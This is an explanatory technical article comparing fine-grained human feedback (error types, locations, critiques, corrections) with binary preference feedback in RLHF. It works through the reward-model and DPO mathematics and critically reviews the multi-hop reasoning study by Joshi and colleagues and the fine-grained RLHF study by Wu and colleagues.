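# Fine-grained human feedback on reasoning errors compared with binary feedback in reinforcement learning from human feedback

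## What binary judgments, error labels and corrections each tell a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is then trained to write answers that the second model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the method was developed for problems whose goals are hard to specify. For example, few people could write down a formula for a tactful reply, even though most can recognize one.

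The usual judgment is binary. A person chooses between two answers, or marks one answer correct or incorrect. Someone who has read an answer closely often knows more than this. They may have noticed the exact sentence where it went wrong, and could name the mistake or correct it. Researchers call this more detailed feedback "fine-grained". They want to know whether training on it improves a model's reasoning enough to justify the extra labor.

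Language models commonly write out a series of steps, called a reasoning chain, before the final answer. An early demonstration, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), found that a large Google model prompted to write such steps scored 75.6% on a set of multi-step questions, where the previous best was 69.4%. A human reader can mark the steps of a chain individually, since one can be false while the others are fine.

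### One wrong answer, and what a person can say about it

Take the question whether the actor who voiced the Genie in Disney's *Aladdin* is still alive. It has two parts, since one must first find out who the actor was. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, calls such an intermediate item a "bridging entity". A language model answered yes, on the grounds that Robin Williams voiced the Genie and that he is still alive. The first step is right and the second is false, because Williams died in 2014. The example comes from Joshi, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Hop Reasoning in LLMs by Learning from Rich Human Feedback*, who gathered detailed human feedback on answers like this one. (Their model put the verdict first and the reasons after it, which makes no difference to what a person can mark.)

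| Form of feedback | What a person might record | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | A rival answer, in which Williams has died, is better | Whether either answer is correct, and which difference decided it |
| Correct or incorrect | Incorrect | Which step failed |
| Error location | Step 2 | What is wrong with step 2 |
| Error type | Factual error | Where the error is, and what the fact should be |
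| Critique | Step 2 has Williams alive, but he died in 2014 | How the finished answer should read |
| Correction | No: Williams voiced the Genie, and he died in 2014 | Which of the changes mattered, if the person also reworded the rest |

The preference doesn't show that the chosen answer is correct. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that it often isn't, since it only has to be better than the alternatives on the screen. If the other answer had named the wrong actor, a sensible labeler might well have preferred the one that treated Williams as alive, and the training data would have included a false statement in the preferred answer.

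The useful distinction between kinds of feedback is what a label describes: how one answer compares with another, whether the final result is correct, where an error is, what kind of error it is, or how to fix it. The word "fine-grained" causes some confusion because an error type is a label from a short fixed list, which makes it as categorical as "correct" or "incorrect". Error types can also locate an error less precisely than binary labels do. Joshi and colleagues had annotators choose error types for the answer as a whole, and the number of the faulty step appears only in the free-text description, whereas marking every step right or wrong locates the error with only binary labels. Adding more values to a scale does not by itself help either. According to Lambert, some labelers recorded preferences on an eight-point scale, from much worse to much better, which developers then reduced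 to a binary signal for training.

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and classified human feedback along nine dimensions. They call pairwise comparison "a very limited way to provide feedback" and note that it is so common that people often take RLHF to mean "RL from human preferences".

### How standard RLHF turns a preference into training

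*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that later work modifies. OpenAI used this method to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

Contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and a pretrained model learned to imitate them. The resulting model is the starting policy, where "policy" means whichever model is learning to produce answers.

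Next comes the reward model. The policy wrote several answers to the same prompt and labelers ranked between four and nine of them at a time. The researchers split each ranking into preference pairs, that is, two answers to one prompt with one marked as better. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, and fitting it requires some assumption about how such numbers turn into human choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two answers with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the chance that a person prefers the first is

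$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of 2 points means that about 88% of choices go to the leader. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the reward model with parameters $\phi$ learns by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

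Suppose the reward model begins by scoring the answer with Williams alive 2 points above the answer in which he has died, and the labeler preferred the latter. The loss on that pair is 2.13. If training reverses the gap, the loss falls to 0.13. Only the gap counts. Add 100 to the score of every answer to the Genie question and the loss stays exactly where it was, so the scores rank answers without certifying any of them. (There are theorems on how much comparisons can teach; they come later.)

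In the last stage the policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ toward

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The second term measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without this penalty, the policy can end up producing text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

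A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution,

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalizing constant that nobody can afford to compute. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward constant depends on the prompt alone, so it vanishes when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference. What is left is a loss on the policy itself. Let $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the factor by which training has made an answer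 $y$ likelier than it was under the starting model. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{\rho_\theta(y_l)}\right)\right].$$

In late 2026 this was still the standard starting point for work on preferences, and *TLRS-DPO* (2026) describes it as the foundation of modern preference alignment. Researchers dispute whether DPO always gives the same result as RLHF, and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the equivalence depends on an implicit assumption. Both methods use the same data, one bit per pair.

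### One score for a long answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats writing as a sequence of decisions, in which each token is an action and the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far. Standard RLHF gives one reward for the whole sequence. In InstructGPT, the reward comes after the final token, and the episode ends there. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of the output raised or lowered that reward.

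The simplest training rule shows the difficulty. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the policy moves in the direction

$$A(x,y)\,\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $A$, the advantage, is the answer's reward minus the average reward for that prompt. One number multiplies every term in the sum. Say the model answers the Genie question four times, always naming Williams, and twice has him dead (reward 1) and twice alive (reward 0). The average is 0.5, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5, and the update makes all of its tokens less likely, including the perfectly good ones that name Williams.

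The two right answers also name Williams, so they raise the probability of his name while the wrong answers lower it. Over the four samples these effects roughly cancel, but the effects on "alive" and "died" do not. Outcome feedback (a judgment of the whole answer or its final result) can therefore teach a model about individual steps, because averaging over samples assigns credit to them. This takes many samples when a chain has fifty steps and one mistake, since the mistake has to be distinguished from all the harmless ways in which the answers differ.

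Averaging does not help when the score doesn't reflect the error. If the model names the wrong actor, but that actor has also died, the final answer of "no" is still correct. A check of the final answer then gives the response full marks, and training reinforces the false step.

Developers have tried to spread the reward across the tokens of an answer. PPO trains a value function, a model that predicts at each token how much reward is still to come, and a sudden drop in the prediction can show where an answer went wrong. But the value function is trained on the same scores given at the end of the answer. InstructGPT also applied a penalty at every token, but that penalty measures distance from the starting model and doesn't measure whether the text is true. Outcome reward models give a probability of success at every token. Developers train them by copying the label for the final answer onto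 each token, and Lambert notes that this doesn't capture errors in the reasoning. In the Genie answer, the true statement about who voiced the character would get the label 0, the same as the false one.

DPO has the same problem. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive multiplies the whole sum by one weight, which is large when the policy's implied reward ranks the pair in the wrong order. The update therefore raises the likelihood of every token in the preferred answer and lowers the likelihood of every token in the rejected one.

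### The competition from automatic checks

Many reasoning models now get their main training signal from a program that checks the final answer and returns 1 or 0. This works for problems with a checkable result, such as a number or code that must pass tests. Lambert, who calls the practice reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, traces it from the open model Tülu 3, which used about 10,000 prompts for it, to DeepSeek R1, whose developers trained on reasoning problems "until convergence". In the 2026 recipes he describes, such as that of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, developers train several specialist models with extensive reinforcement learning, then combine their skills in one model. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay its author labels speculative, describes the typical reward as a single number, often binary, at the end of an output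 that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Such a check gives one bit, as a preference does. Unlike a preference, it is absolute, so two wrong answers both get 0, and it is easy to repeat. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts 5.3 million scored answers in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1. Annotators will not write critiques on that scale. For mathematics and code, then, rich human feedback should be judged by whether it adds something to the huge amount of binary feedback that programs can supply. The Genie question is a borderline case, since a program can check "yes" or "no" but a guess is right half the time.

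### Counting the bits

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A label with $n$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits. For a reasoning chain of eight steps the ceilings are these:

| Judgment | Possible values | Bits at most |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two answers is better | 2 | 1 |
| The first wrong step, or none | 9 | 3.2 |
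| The first wrong step and one of four error types, or no error | 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 | 5.0 |
| Right or wrong for each of the eight steps | 2⁸ = 256 | 8 |

If the annotator can tick several of the four error types for the wrong step, as Joshi and colleagues allowed for whole answers, the number of possibilities rises from 33 to 121, or 6.9 bits. Free text has no natural limit, but the information it carries can be estimated. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord estimates that a token carries at most 16 bits, and about 3 for a model that already predicts text well. At 3 bits per token, a twenty-token correction of the Genie answer would carry about 60 bits.

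In practice, labels carry less information than their theoretical maximum. A pass-or-fail mark provides 1 bit only when the model succeeds half the time, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay. If the model is right nine times in ten, the mark provides an average of 0.47 bits because the result is easier to predict. Step labels also provide less information if most chains contain no error.

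Disagreement among labelers further reduces the information in each comparison. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If each pair has a right answer and labelers miss it independently and equally often, each labeler errs on about one pair in six, and a comparison carries 0.36 bits instead of 1. Pairs from the same ranking also overlap in the information they carry. A strict ranking of nine answers produces 36 pairs but holds at most 18.5 bits, rather than 36. Because of this overlap, the reward model overfitted within a single pass when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs into one dataset and treated them as separate examples.

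Feedback that carries little information can still improve a model, so the table should not be read as a ranking of usefulness. Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, and rewarded only correct answers. At one bit per attempt, the entire run provided at most 320,000 bits of feedback, yet accuracy rose. Training an add-on of about 3 million parameters worked as well as adjusting all 8 billion of the model's parameters.

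*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* explains that reinforcement learning can work with few bits because the reward bit concerns only whether the task succeeds. Training a model to imitate text applies a loss to every token, so it supplies far more bits, but nearly all of them concern wording that doesn't affect success. The essay's best evidence is that training a model to imitate its own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, although imitation draws many more bits from the same kind of text. This is an observation from practice, not an experimental result, but it is directly relevant to corrections. Of the 60 bits in the Genie correction, the useful part is "no" and "died in 2014". The rest is the annotator's phrasing, which a model that imitates the correction also learns.

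By the same standard, the 3 bits of an error location seem useful for their size, since they solve the credit-assignment problem directly. The usefulness of the 2 bits of an error type is less clear. The policy can't learn from the label "factual error" that Williams died, though the label could help a model that looks for errors.

The bit count does matter at the other extreme, where the model almost never succeeds. At a success rate of 1%, a pass-or-fail mark provides 0.08 bits on average. If the model lacks the fact that Williams died, marking its chains wrong will not supply it, but a one-line correction will. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* acknowledges that reinforcement learning in general works on tasks that a strong model can already sometimes do, but provides too few bits for learning from scratch. Corrections should therefore be worth collecting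 mainly when the model lacks knowledge, and binary rewards should work best for making it reliable at tasks it can already sometimes do. This prediction comes from the arithmetic and has to be tested experimentally.

### Ways to train on richer feedback

The plainest use of a correction is to fine-tune the model to produce it when given the question.

A correction can also be used in DPO as the preferred answer, with the original faulty answer as the rejected one. If the annotator changed only the bad passage, the two answers are identical up to the first edit. The gradient cancels exactly over those shared tokens, so only the tokens from the first edit onward contribute to the update.

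Reward models trained on error locations and types can each score every sentence or step for one kind of error, so the policy receives several rewards over the course of a response instead of one at the end.

A model can be trained to read a question and a faulty answer, then write a critique of the answer or name its error type. Joshi and colleagues trained on this task alongside imitation of the correction. In another of their variants, the model named the error type before writing the corrected answer.

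Lambert describes the general tradeoff as a richer learning signal in exchange for more complicated data collection. But each training method discards part of the feedback. Training a model to imitate corrections leaves out the faulty answer, and DPO on a corrected pair does not use the error type. Whether or not an experiment finds that rich feedback beats binary feedback, the result may be due to the training method, the number of examples, or the hours of human work spent on them.

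## Error types, explanations and corrected answers on multi-hop questions

The answer about the Genie comes from a dataset in which people recorded an error type, a critique and a correction for the same reasoning chain. Researchers can therefore leave out one kind of feedback and see whether a model trained on the rest does worse. Joshi and colleagues at New York University, Amazon and UC San Diego ran this test on a small scale and presented it in February 2024 at the AAAI workshop *Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning in the Era of Large Language Models*.

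The multi-hop questions, which require combining two or more facts, came from two datasets, StrategyQA and Sports Understanding. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that don't spell out the steps needed to answer them. According to the research institute Ai2, each question comes with its answer, a breakdown into steps, and Wikipedia paragraphs as evidence. Sports Understanding asks whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible. For example, "Johnny Gaudreau nutmegged the defender" is implausible because Gaudreau played ice hockey, and a nutmeg is a football move in which a player passes the ball through an opponent's legs.

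### The annotation task

Two openly available models wrote the faulty answers: GPT-J for StrategyQA and Flan-T5 for Sports Understanding. An annotator saw the question, the model's answer and its explanation split into steps, then did four things in this order:

1. Break the question into simpler subquestions. The researchers added this task after a pilot, because it got annotators thinking about the problem and improved the rest of their work.
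2. Correct the answer and explanation, in a text box that already contained the model's version.
3. Tick one or more of four error types.
4. Describe each error in words, including the exact step where it occurred and why the chosen type applied.

The researchers chose the four types because they were the most common in the models' output.

| Error type | StrategyQA | Sports Understanding |
|---|---|---|
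| Missing facts | 50.4% | 46.1% |
| Factual error | 27.6% | 38.1% |
| Irrelevant facts | 14.6% | 3.9% |
| Logical inconsistency | 11.2% | 5.2% |
| No error | 17.6% | 31.3% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a chain can have several faults. Missing facts are the most common fault in both columns, and they are hard to locate in a particular step. If a chain leaves out a fact the answer depends on, every step in it may be true, leaving an annotator who marks steps right or wrong with no error to mark.

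The table also shows that the error types convey more information than a plain verdict. Since 82.4% of the StrategyQA chains were faulty, a label of "sound" or "faulty" carries only 0.67 bits on average, compared with at most 3.0 bits for the four tick boxes.

After pilots of 30 and 200 examples and a video call to go over their mistakes, ten annotators spent close to a month giving feedback on 1,565 StrategyQA chains and 796 from Sports Understanding. Each person averaged about 236 chains, or roughly a dozen per working day. Joshi and colleagues don't report how often two annotators agreed about the same chain, so it is hard to know how reliable the error types are.

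### Three ways to train on the feedback

They trained Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Here $q$ is the question, $m$ is the faulty answer with its explanation, $c$ is the correction, $t$ is the error type and $d$ is the description. None of the three methods uses the subquestions.

Multitask learning treats each kind of feedback as a separate exercise for the same model:

$$\max_\theta\; p_\theta(c\mid q) + p_\theta(t\mid q,m) + p_\theta(d\mid q,m).$$

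The model is trained to answer the question correctly, name the error in a faulty answer, and explain that error. Each task has its own instruction, such as "Predict error in the given answer". For a new question, the model receives only the instruction for answering. Training on naming and explaining errors can therefore improve its answers only through the parameters that all three tasks share.

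Weighted self-consistency starts from the same trained model but has it answer each question several times. Ordinary self-consistency takes a majority vote over such samples. Here the model first checks each sampled answer $a_i$ for errors, and an answer that fails the check counts for less:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[\,a_i \text{ concludes } y\,], \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model finds no error in } a_i\\ \alpha < 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

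Say the model answers the Genie question five times, and the researchers have set $\alpha$ to 0.5:

| Sample | Conclusion | Model's own check | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, Williams is alive | Factual error | 0.5 |
| 2 | Yes, Williams is alive | Factual error | 0.5 |
| 3 | Yes, Williams is alive | Factual error | 0.5 |
| 4 | No, Williams died in 2014 | No error | 1 |
| 5 | No, Williams died in 2014 | No error | 1 |

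A plain majority vote gives yes, by three to two, while the weighted vote gives no, by 2 to 1.5. The weighted result is the same for any $\alpha$ below two thirds, provided that the checks are right. If the model wrongly finds an error in sample 5, the vote is tied at 1.5 each. If it finds errors in every sample, all the weights are equal and the result is yes again.

Refinement gives the model a draft to repair. The model learns to write the error type and then the correction, as one piece of text:

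$$\max_\theta\; p_\theta(t;c\mid q,m) = p_\theta(t\mid q,m)\;p_\theta(c\mid q,m,t).$$

In the second factor, the model uses the error type it has identified to write the correction. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) blog post *Improve multi-hop reasoning in LLMs by learning from rich human feedback* explains how to repeat the procedure. An untrained model drafts an answer, and the trained model identifies the error and rewrites the draft. The trained model then checks and revises its own rewrite until it outputs "no error" or reaches a fixed number of rounds. With the Genie draft, a successful first round would produce "factual error" and the corrected answer, and a second round would produce "no error".

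### Accuracy on new questions

The baseline was in-context learning, with four worked examples in Llama 2's prompt and no training. Joshi and colleagues tested every method on roughly 200 new questions from each dataset and scored only the final yes-or-no answer.

| Method | StrategyQA | Sports Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 60.4% ± 1.2 | 59.7% ± 4.4 |
| Multitask learning | 60.8% ± 1.0 | 74.7% ± 1.2 |
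| Weighted self-consistency | 57.9% ± 1.6 | 68.2% ± 0.6 |
| Refinement | 55.5% ± 1.8 | 75.8% ± 0.5 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs. They don't include the variation due to the choice of test questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 3 points with about 200 questions. The 15-point gain on Sports Understanding is far too large to be due to chance. On StrategyQA, multitask learning got about one more question right than the baseline, and the other two methods scored below the baseline.

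The difference between the datasets probably comes from how much learning from one question helps with others. In one published example, Llama 2 had to say whether the sentence "Jacob Markstrom backhanded a shot" was plausible. Before training it answered no, then explained that Markstrom is an ice hockey player and that a backhanded shot is an ice hockey shot. It already had the facts but drew the wrong conclusion from them. It made the same mistake about Evgeni Malkin passing a puck, and got both questions right after training. Many of these questions can be answered with a single rule (find the athlete's sport, find the sport the action belongs to, see whether they match), and a few hundred examples could well be enough to teach it. StrategyQA has no such rule, so learning that Robin Williams died in 2014 doesn't help with a question about methane from cows.

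This complicates the prediction that corrections help most when a model lacks knowledge. A correction supplies the missing fact for its own question, but a test on other questions doesn't measure that gain. The improvement here seems to have come where the model already had the facts, though three printed examples are weak evidence for this.

It is also unclear how much the corrected reasoning contributed. Llama 2 learned to write its verdict first, so under multitask learning the explanation it writes afterward can't influence that verdict. Training on better explanations may still have improved the model's parameters, but most of the effect may have come from the binary yes or no at the start of each correction.

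A simple control would have shown whether the 15 points required ten annotators or just 796 questions with their answers. The published data, *rich-feedback-reasoning* (Joshi, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2023), include the original entry for every question along with its correct answer, so the researchers could have trained Llama 2 on the questions and those answers alone, at no annotation cost.

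The gain did not appear with another model either. In the experiment AWS describes, researchers trained Flan-T5 on the same feedback, and none of the three methods beat in-context learning. On Sports Understanding, the untrained model scored 58.5% and the trained versions scored between 51.3% and 57.0%. On StrategyQA, the untrained model scored 67.4% and the best trained version scored 66.2%. The Sports Understanding result is somewhat surprising, since Flan-T5 wrote those reasoning chains and was nominally learning from its own mistakes. Amazon sells human labeling and the post ends by recommending it, so there is little reason to suspect that these results are too pessimistic.

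### Taking away the error types and the descriptions

To find out which feedback mattered, Joshi and colleagues repeated the multitask training twice, once without error types and once without descriptions.

| Feedback used in training | StrategyQA | Sports Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections, error types and descriptions | 61.6% | 75.5% |
| Corrections and descriptions | 61.6% | 76.5% |
| Corrections and error types | 61.1% | 79.5% |

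Leaving out the error types made no difference on StrategyQA. On Sports Understanding, the score was slightly higher without the error types and 4 points higher without the descriptions. The three Sports Understanding scores correspond to 151, 153 and 159 correct answers on a 200-question test. A difference of eight questions is not much more than one standard error, which is too little to conclude that descriptions do harm. Reliably detecting a true difference of 4 points would take about 1,700 questions, assuming the two models make their mistakes independently.

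The researchers infer that the corrections "were probably more valuable" than the error types or the descriptions. This may be right, but they reached it by elimination. They trained every version of the model on corrections, so they couldn't measure what corrections add. They also removed error types and descriptions separately, never together. A description such as "in step 2, the explanation incorrectly mentions that he is still alive" already shows that the error is factual. If the two kinds of feedback overlap this much, removing either one may not hurt performance, even if removing both would.

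Multitask learning is also a poor test of whether error types are useful, because the model doesn't name an error before it answers a new question. Refinement does require the model to name one, and its 75.8% on Sports Understanding was the best score in the main comparison. But that score is only about two questions ahead of multitask learning, and the researchers did not train a version of refinement that skips the diagnosis. Later studies test error types more directly. In *Reason, Reward, Refine* (2026), for example, feedback specific to each error type had mixed effects on small models solving physics problems.

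Because annotators edited the model's own text, comparing the two versions shows which words they changed, and so roughly where the error was. The training methods ignore this information. *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of comparison to correct reasoning chains. A user edits the faulty passage directly, and a text-comparison algorithm finds the edit. The system then emphasizes the changed words, drops most of what came after them, and has the model answer again. The paper reports that this improved the success rate of corrections by over 25% compared with explaining the mistake in a follow-up message, and used about 40% fewer tokens. But the edit guides only the next answer, and the answering model learns nothing lasting from it. In multitask learning the model does learn from the correction, but it doesn't see the original alongside it, so it cannot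 distinguish a repaired passage from one that needed no repair.

### Can the trained model recognize a faulty answer?

Joshi and colleagues put more weight on their finding that training made the model "better at judging the correctness of its own answer". They took 173 further StrategyQA chains that the annotators had assessed, set four aside as examples for the untrained model's prompt, and asked the trained and untrained models whether each of the others contained an error. A model got credit for reporting any error in a faulty chain, even if it named the wrong type.

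Total accuracy is misleading here because the great majority of the chains were faulty. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the scores on faulty and sound chains. It is (100 + 29.3) / 2, or 64.7%, for the trained model and (9.7 + 92.0) / 2, or 50.9%, for the untrained one.

| Judge | Faulty chains caught | Sound chains accepted | Total accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
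| Untrained Llama 2 | 9.7% | 92.0% | 21.8% | 50.9% |
| Llama 2 after multitask learning | 100% | 29.3% | 89.5% | 64.7% |
| Always answering "error" | 100% | 0% | 85.7% | 50.0% |

Training raised Llama 2's total accuracy from 21.8% to 89.5%, largely because the model went from approving almost every reasoning chain to rejecting almost every one, in a test where almost all the chains were wrong. The percentages imply that only about 25 chains were sound. The trained model accepted around seven of these, which account for its entire lead over a rule that always answers "error".

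The trained model's balanced accuracy of 64.7% is better than the 50% of a judge that can't tell good chains from bad, and it never approved a faulty chain. Still, it would make a poor judge of a more competent model. If that model's chains were sound 60% of the time, and both judges kept the same rates of catching faulty chains and accepting sound ones, the trained judge would be right 57.6% of the time and the untrained one 59.1%. The trained judge's tendency to reject sound chains probably comes from its training data, in which more than four out of five StrategyQA chains were faulty.

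The model's tendency to reject sound answers could also explain the disappointing results of weighted self-consistency, which depends on these checks. In the vote on the Genie question, the correct answer wins only if the model accepts both samples that say Williams died. If it accepts each sound answer independently with a probability of 29.3%, it accepts both about 9% of the time. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers do not report the score of a plain majority vote.

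The phrase "its own answer" also seems inaccurate. According to Joshi and colleagues' data description, GPT-J wrote the StrategyQA chains, apparently including the 173 in this test, which would mean Llama 2 was judging another model's work. That is a useful skill for a reward model, but it doesn't show that Llama 2 can recognize mistakes it has just made. The researchers also describe the result as better calibration. Calibration usually means that a model that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time, and a test that records only "error" or "no error" can't measure that.

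Flan-T5 did less well on the same task. AWS reports that training raised the model's total accuracy from 30.2% to 74.0%, which is below the roughly 86% that always answering "error" would have scored. AWS presents the increase as an improvement in the model's awareness of its errors.

### What is missing for a comparison with binary feedback

The AWS post contrasts this approach with RLHF, where feedback is "limited to categorical and usually binary", but neither the post nor the paper includes a model trained on binary preferences. The baseline received no training, so the gain on Sports Understanding is relative to no feedback. The researchers could have built a binary version from their data by pairing each correction with the faulty answer it replaced, or by keeping only whether the annotators had found an error. A fair comparison would also need to account for the annotators' time, since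 picking the better of two answers is much quicker than writing subquestions, a correction and an explanation.

The study also didn't use reinforcement learning. It trained Llama 2 to imitate human-written text and never rewarded the model's own answers. The results therefore can't show whether error types or locations help with credit assignment, which is the main theoretical argument for collecting them.

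Another limitation is that the errors came from GPT-J and Flan-T5, while Llama 2 learned from them in the main experiment. Feedback on GPT-J's mistakes helps Llama 2 only to the extent that the two models make similar mistakes. In RLHF, by contrast, people usually judge answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, and researchers can collect new judgments as the model's mistakes change.

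Joshi and colleagues suggested that others might use their data to evaluate verifiers, models that check reasoning. No published study seems to have done so. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) introduced a benchmark for this purpose and drew on both StrategyQA and Sports Understanding, but it used new reasoning chains from three other models.

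## Marking which sentence is wrong and how, compared with choosing the better answer

An earlier study included reinforcement learning and a model trained on preferences, both missing from Joshi and colleagues' experiment. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had the same annotators mark errors and choose between answers, then trained a policy on each kind of feedback. Their method, fine-grained RLHF, gives the policy rewards during an answer, each tied to a passage and a kind of error.

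The main experiment used T5-large, a Google model with about 770 million parameters, and a smaller experiment used GPT-2. Both models are old now, but the study still matters because it compares the two kinds of human feedback directly and other researchers have kept using its data.

### Two jobs for the same annotators

The questions came from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions that need paragraph-long answers. For example, "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" has two right answers, because Arthur Meighen replaced Robert Borden that year. The model received the relevant Wikipedia passages along with each question. A factual error therefore meant a statement that the passages contradicted or didn't support, which is easier to check than whether a statement is true in general.

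To build the QA-FEEDBACK dataset, the researchers fine-tuned T5-large on 1,000 human-written answers and had it answer about 2,850 further training questions. Fifteen crowdworkers, picked from about 70 who took a qualification test, highlighted the errors in one answer to each question.

| Error category | Text unit | Agreement between two workers |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Sub-sentence (split at commas and semicolons) | 83% |
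| Incorrect or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% |

Workers highlighted exact words, but two workers rarely agreed on where an error began and ended, so the researchers settled for text units on which they did agree. The percentages also include chance agreement. Workers judged 75% of answers incomplete, and two people who each gave that verdict at random, at the same rate, would agree 62.5% of the time.

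After marking the errors, the worker rewrote the answer to fix them. In the preference task, the workers saw four answers to a question and compared all six pairs, with ties allowed. Wu and colleagues discarded the ties and kept 14,981 pairs.

Either job took about six minutes per question and paid $1.65 on average, so the comparison is fair on labor costs. Writing an answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes. The two jobs also supply similar amounts of information. Six minutes of error marking produced about five usable sub-sentence labels and two sentence labels, or at most 7 bits, plus the material on completeness. A ranking of four answers without ties holds at most 4.6 bits. If error marking trains a much better model, the likely reason is what the bits describe, or how reliable they are. (In both jobs the workers could look at a human-written reference answer, which annotators of new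 questions wouldn't have.)

### From marked errors to rewards

Each error category has its own reward model, a small network that takes the question and the answer as input. The relevance model predicts whether each sub-sentence contains an error and returns +1 for no error and −1 for an error. The factuality model does the same for each sentence and also takes the passages as input. The completeness model returns one number for the whole answer and is trained on pairs of answers with the same loss as an ordinary preference reward model.

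The reward for token $t$ combines all three:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbf{1}[\,t = T_j^k\,]\; w_k\, R_k(x,y,j)\;-\;\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here $L_k$ is the number of text units for category $k$, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the last token in unit $j$. The weights are $w_1 = 0.3$ for relevance, $w_2 = 0.5$ for factuality and $w_3 = 0.3$ for completeness. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

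Suppose the policy answers the Genie question with "Robin Williams voiced the Genie in *Aladdin*. He died in 2004. He was 63 when he died." Only the year is wrong. If the relevance and factuality models are correct about every sentence and the completeness model returns 0.2, the rewards before the penalty are these:

| Sentence | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Total at its last token | With one preference score $s$ |
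|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams voiced the Genie | +0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.8 | 0 |
| He died in 2004 | +0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.2 | 0 |
| He was 63 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.06 | +0.86 | $s$ |

If the policy writes 2014 instead, the value in the second row rises to +0.8 and the other rows stay the same. With a preference score, the correction would change $s$, which comes after the sentence about his age.

PPO then spreads each unexpected gain or loss backward over earlier tokens, multiplying it by a factor $\lambda$ at each step. After a search for the best value, the researchers chose 0.95 for fine-grained rewards and 0.99 for preference rewards. With no other discounting, 36% of a loss remains 20 tokens earlier at 0.95, and 82% at 0.99. The faster decay can work for fine-grained rewards because they arrive close to the error.

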